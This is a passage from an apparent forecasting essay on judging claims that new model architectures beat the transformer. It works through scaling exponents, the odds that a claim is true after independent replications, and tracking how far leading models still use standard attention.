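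Suppose a new design matches the transformer at 10²⁰ FLOP but has an exponent of 0.116, compared with the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for the transformer. Its advantage then grows with training compute C as C^0.25. With 10²⁴ FLOP, it would do as well as a transformer trained with 10²⁵, a tenfold gain that nobody could see in a test at 10²⁰. At the rental price assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁰ FLOP costs about $140, so even a university group could measure the exponent.

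Extrapolating to more compute increases the predicted gain, but it also magnifies the effect of small errors in the exponent. If the true exponent were 0.104, the gain at 10²⁴ FLOP would be threefold instead of tenfold. A steeper slope in small models is a good reason to run a larger test, but forecasters shouldn't count it as a breakthrough yet.

**Independent replication** at larger scales is slower but more convincing. Most published changes to the transformer failed when other researchers tested them, so a single impressive result should carry little weight. Suppose 1 in 100 claims of a tenfold gain is true, a true claim passes an independent test 80% of the time, and a false one passes 5% of the time. A claim that passed one such test would then have about a 14% chance of being true.

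| Independent tests passed | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 72% |
| 3 | 98% |

The probability rises this fast only if the tests are independent. If three groups copied the same badly tuned version of AdamW, they would repeat the same error, and their agreement would be weak evidence. At least one test should also use a model close to the size of those that companies sell, since many gains shrink as models approach that size.

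**Displacement** is the closest of these signs to an adoption count, but it includes only developers who give up a method that already works, and leaves out those who had nothing good to replace. A company that retrains its best model with an unfamiliar design has to rewrite software and risk an expensive failure, so its decision is strong evidence that it expects a large gain.

Forecasters can learn more from new models than from the total number in use, because old transformers will stay in service for years after a successor appears. They could therefore track how much of each new design still relies on standard attention. In the open hybrids that Raschka catalogued in late 2026, standard attention makes up about an eighth to a quarter of the main layers. If leading models stopped using it without losing accuracy, attention would no longer be the dominant method. Tracking attention's share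 would still miss advances like reasoning training, so forecasters would also need to measure savings in compute.
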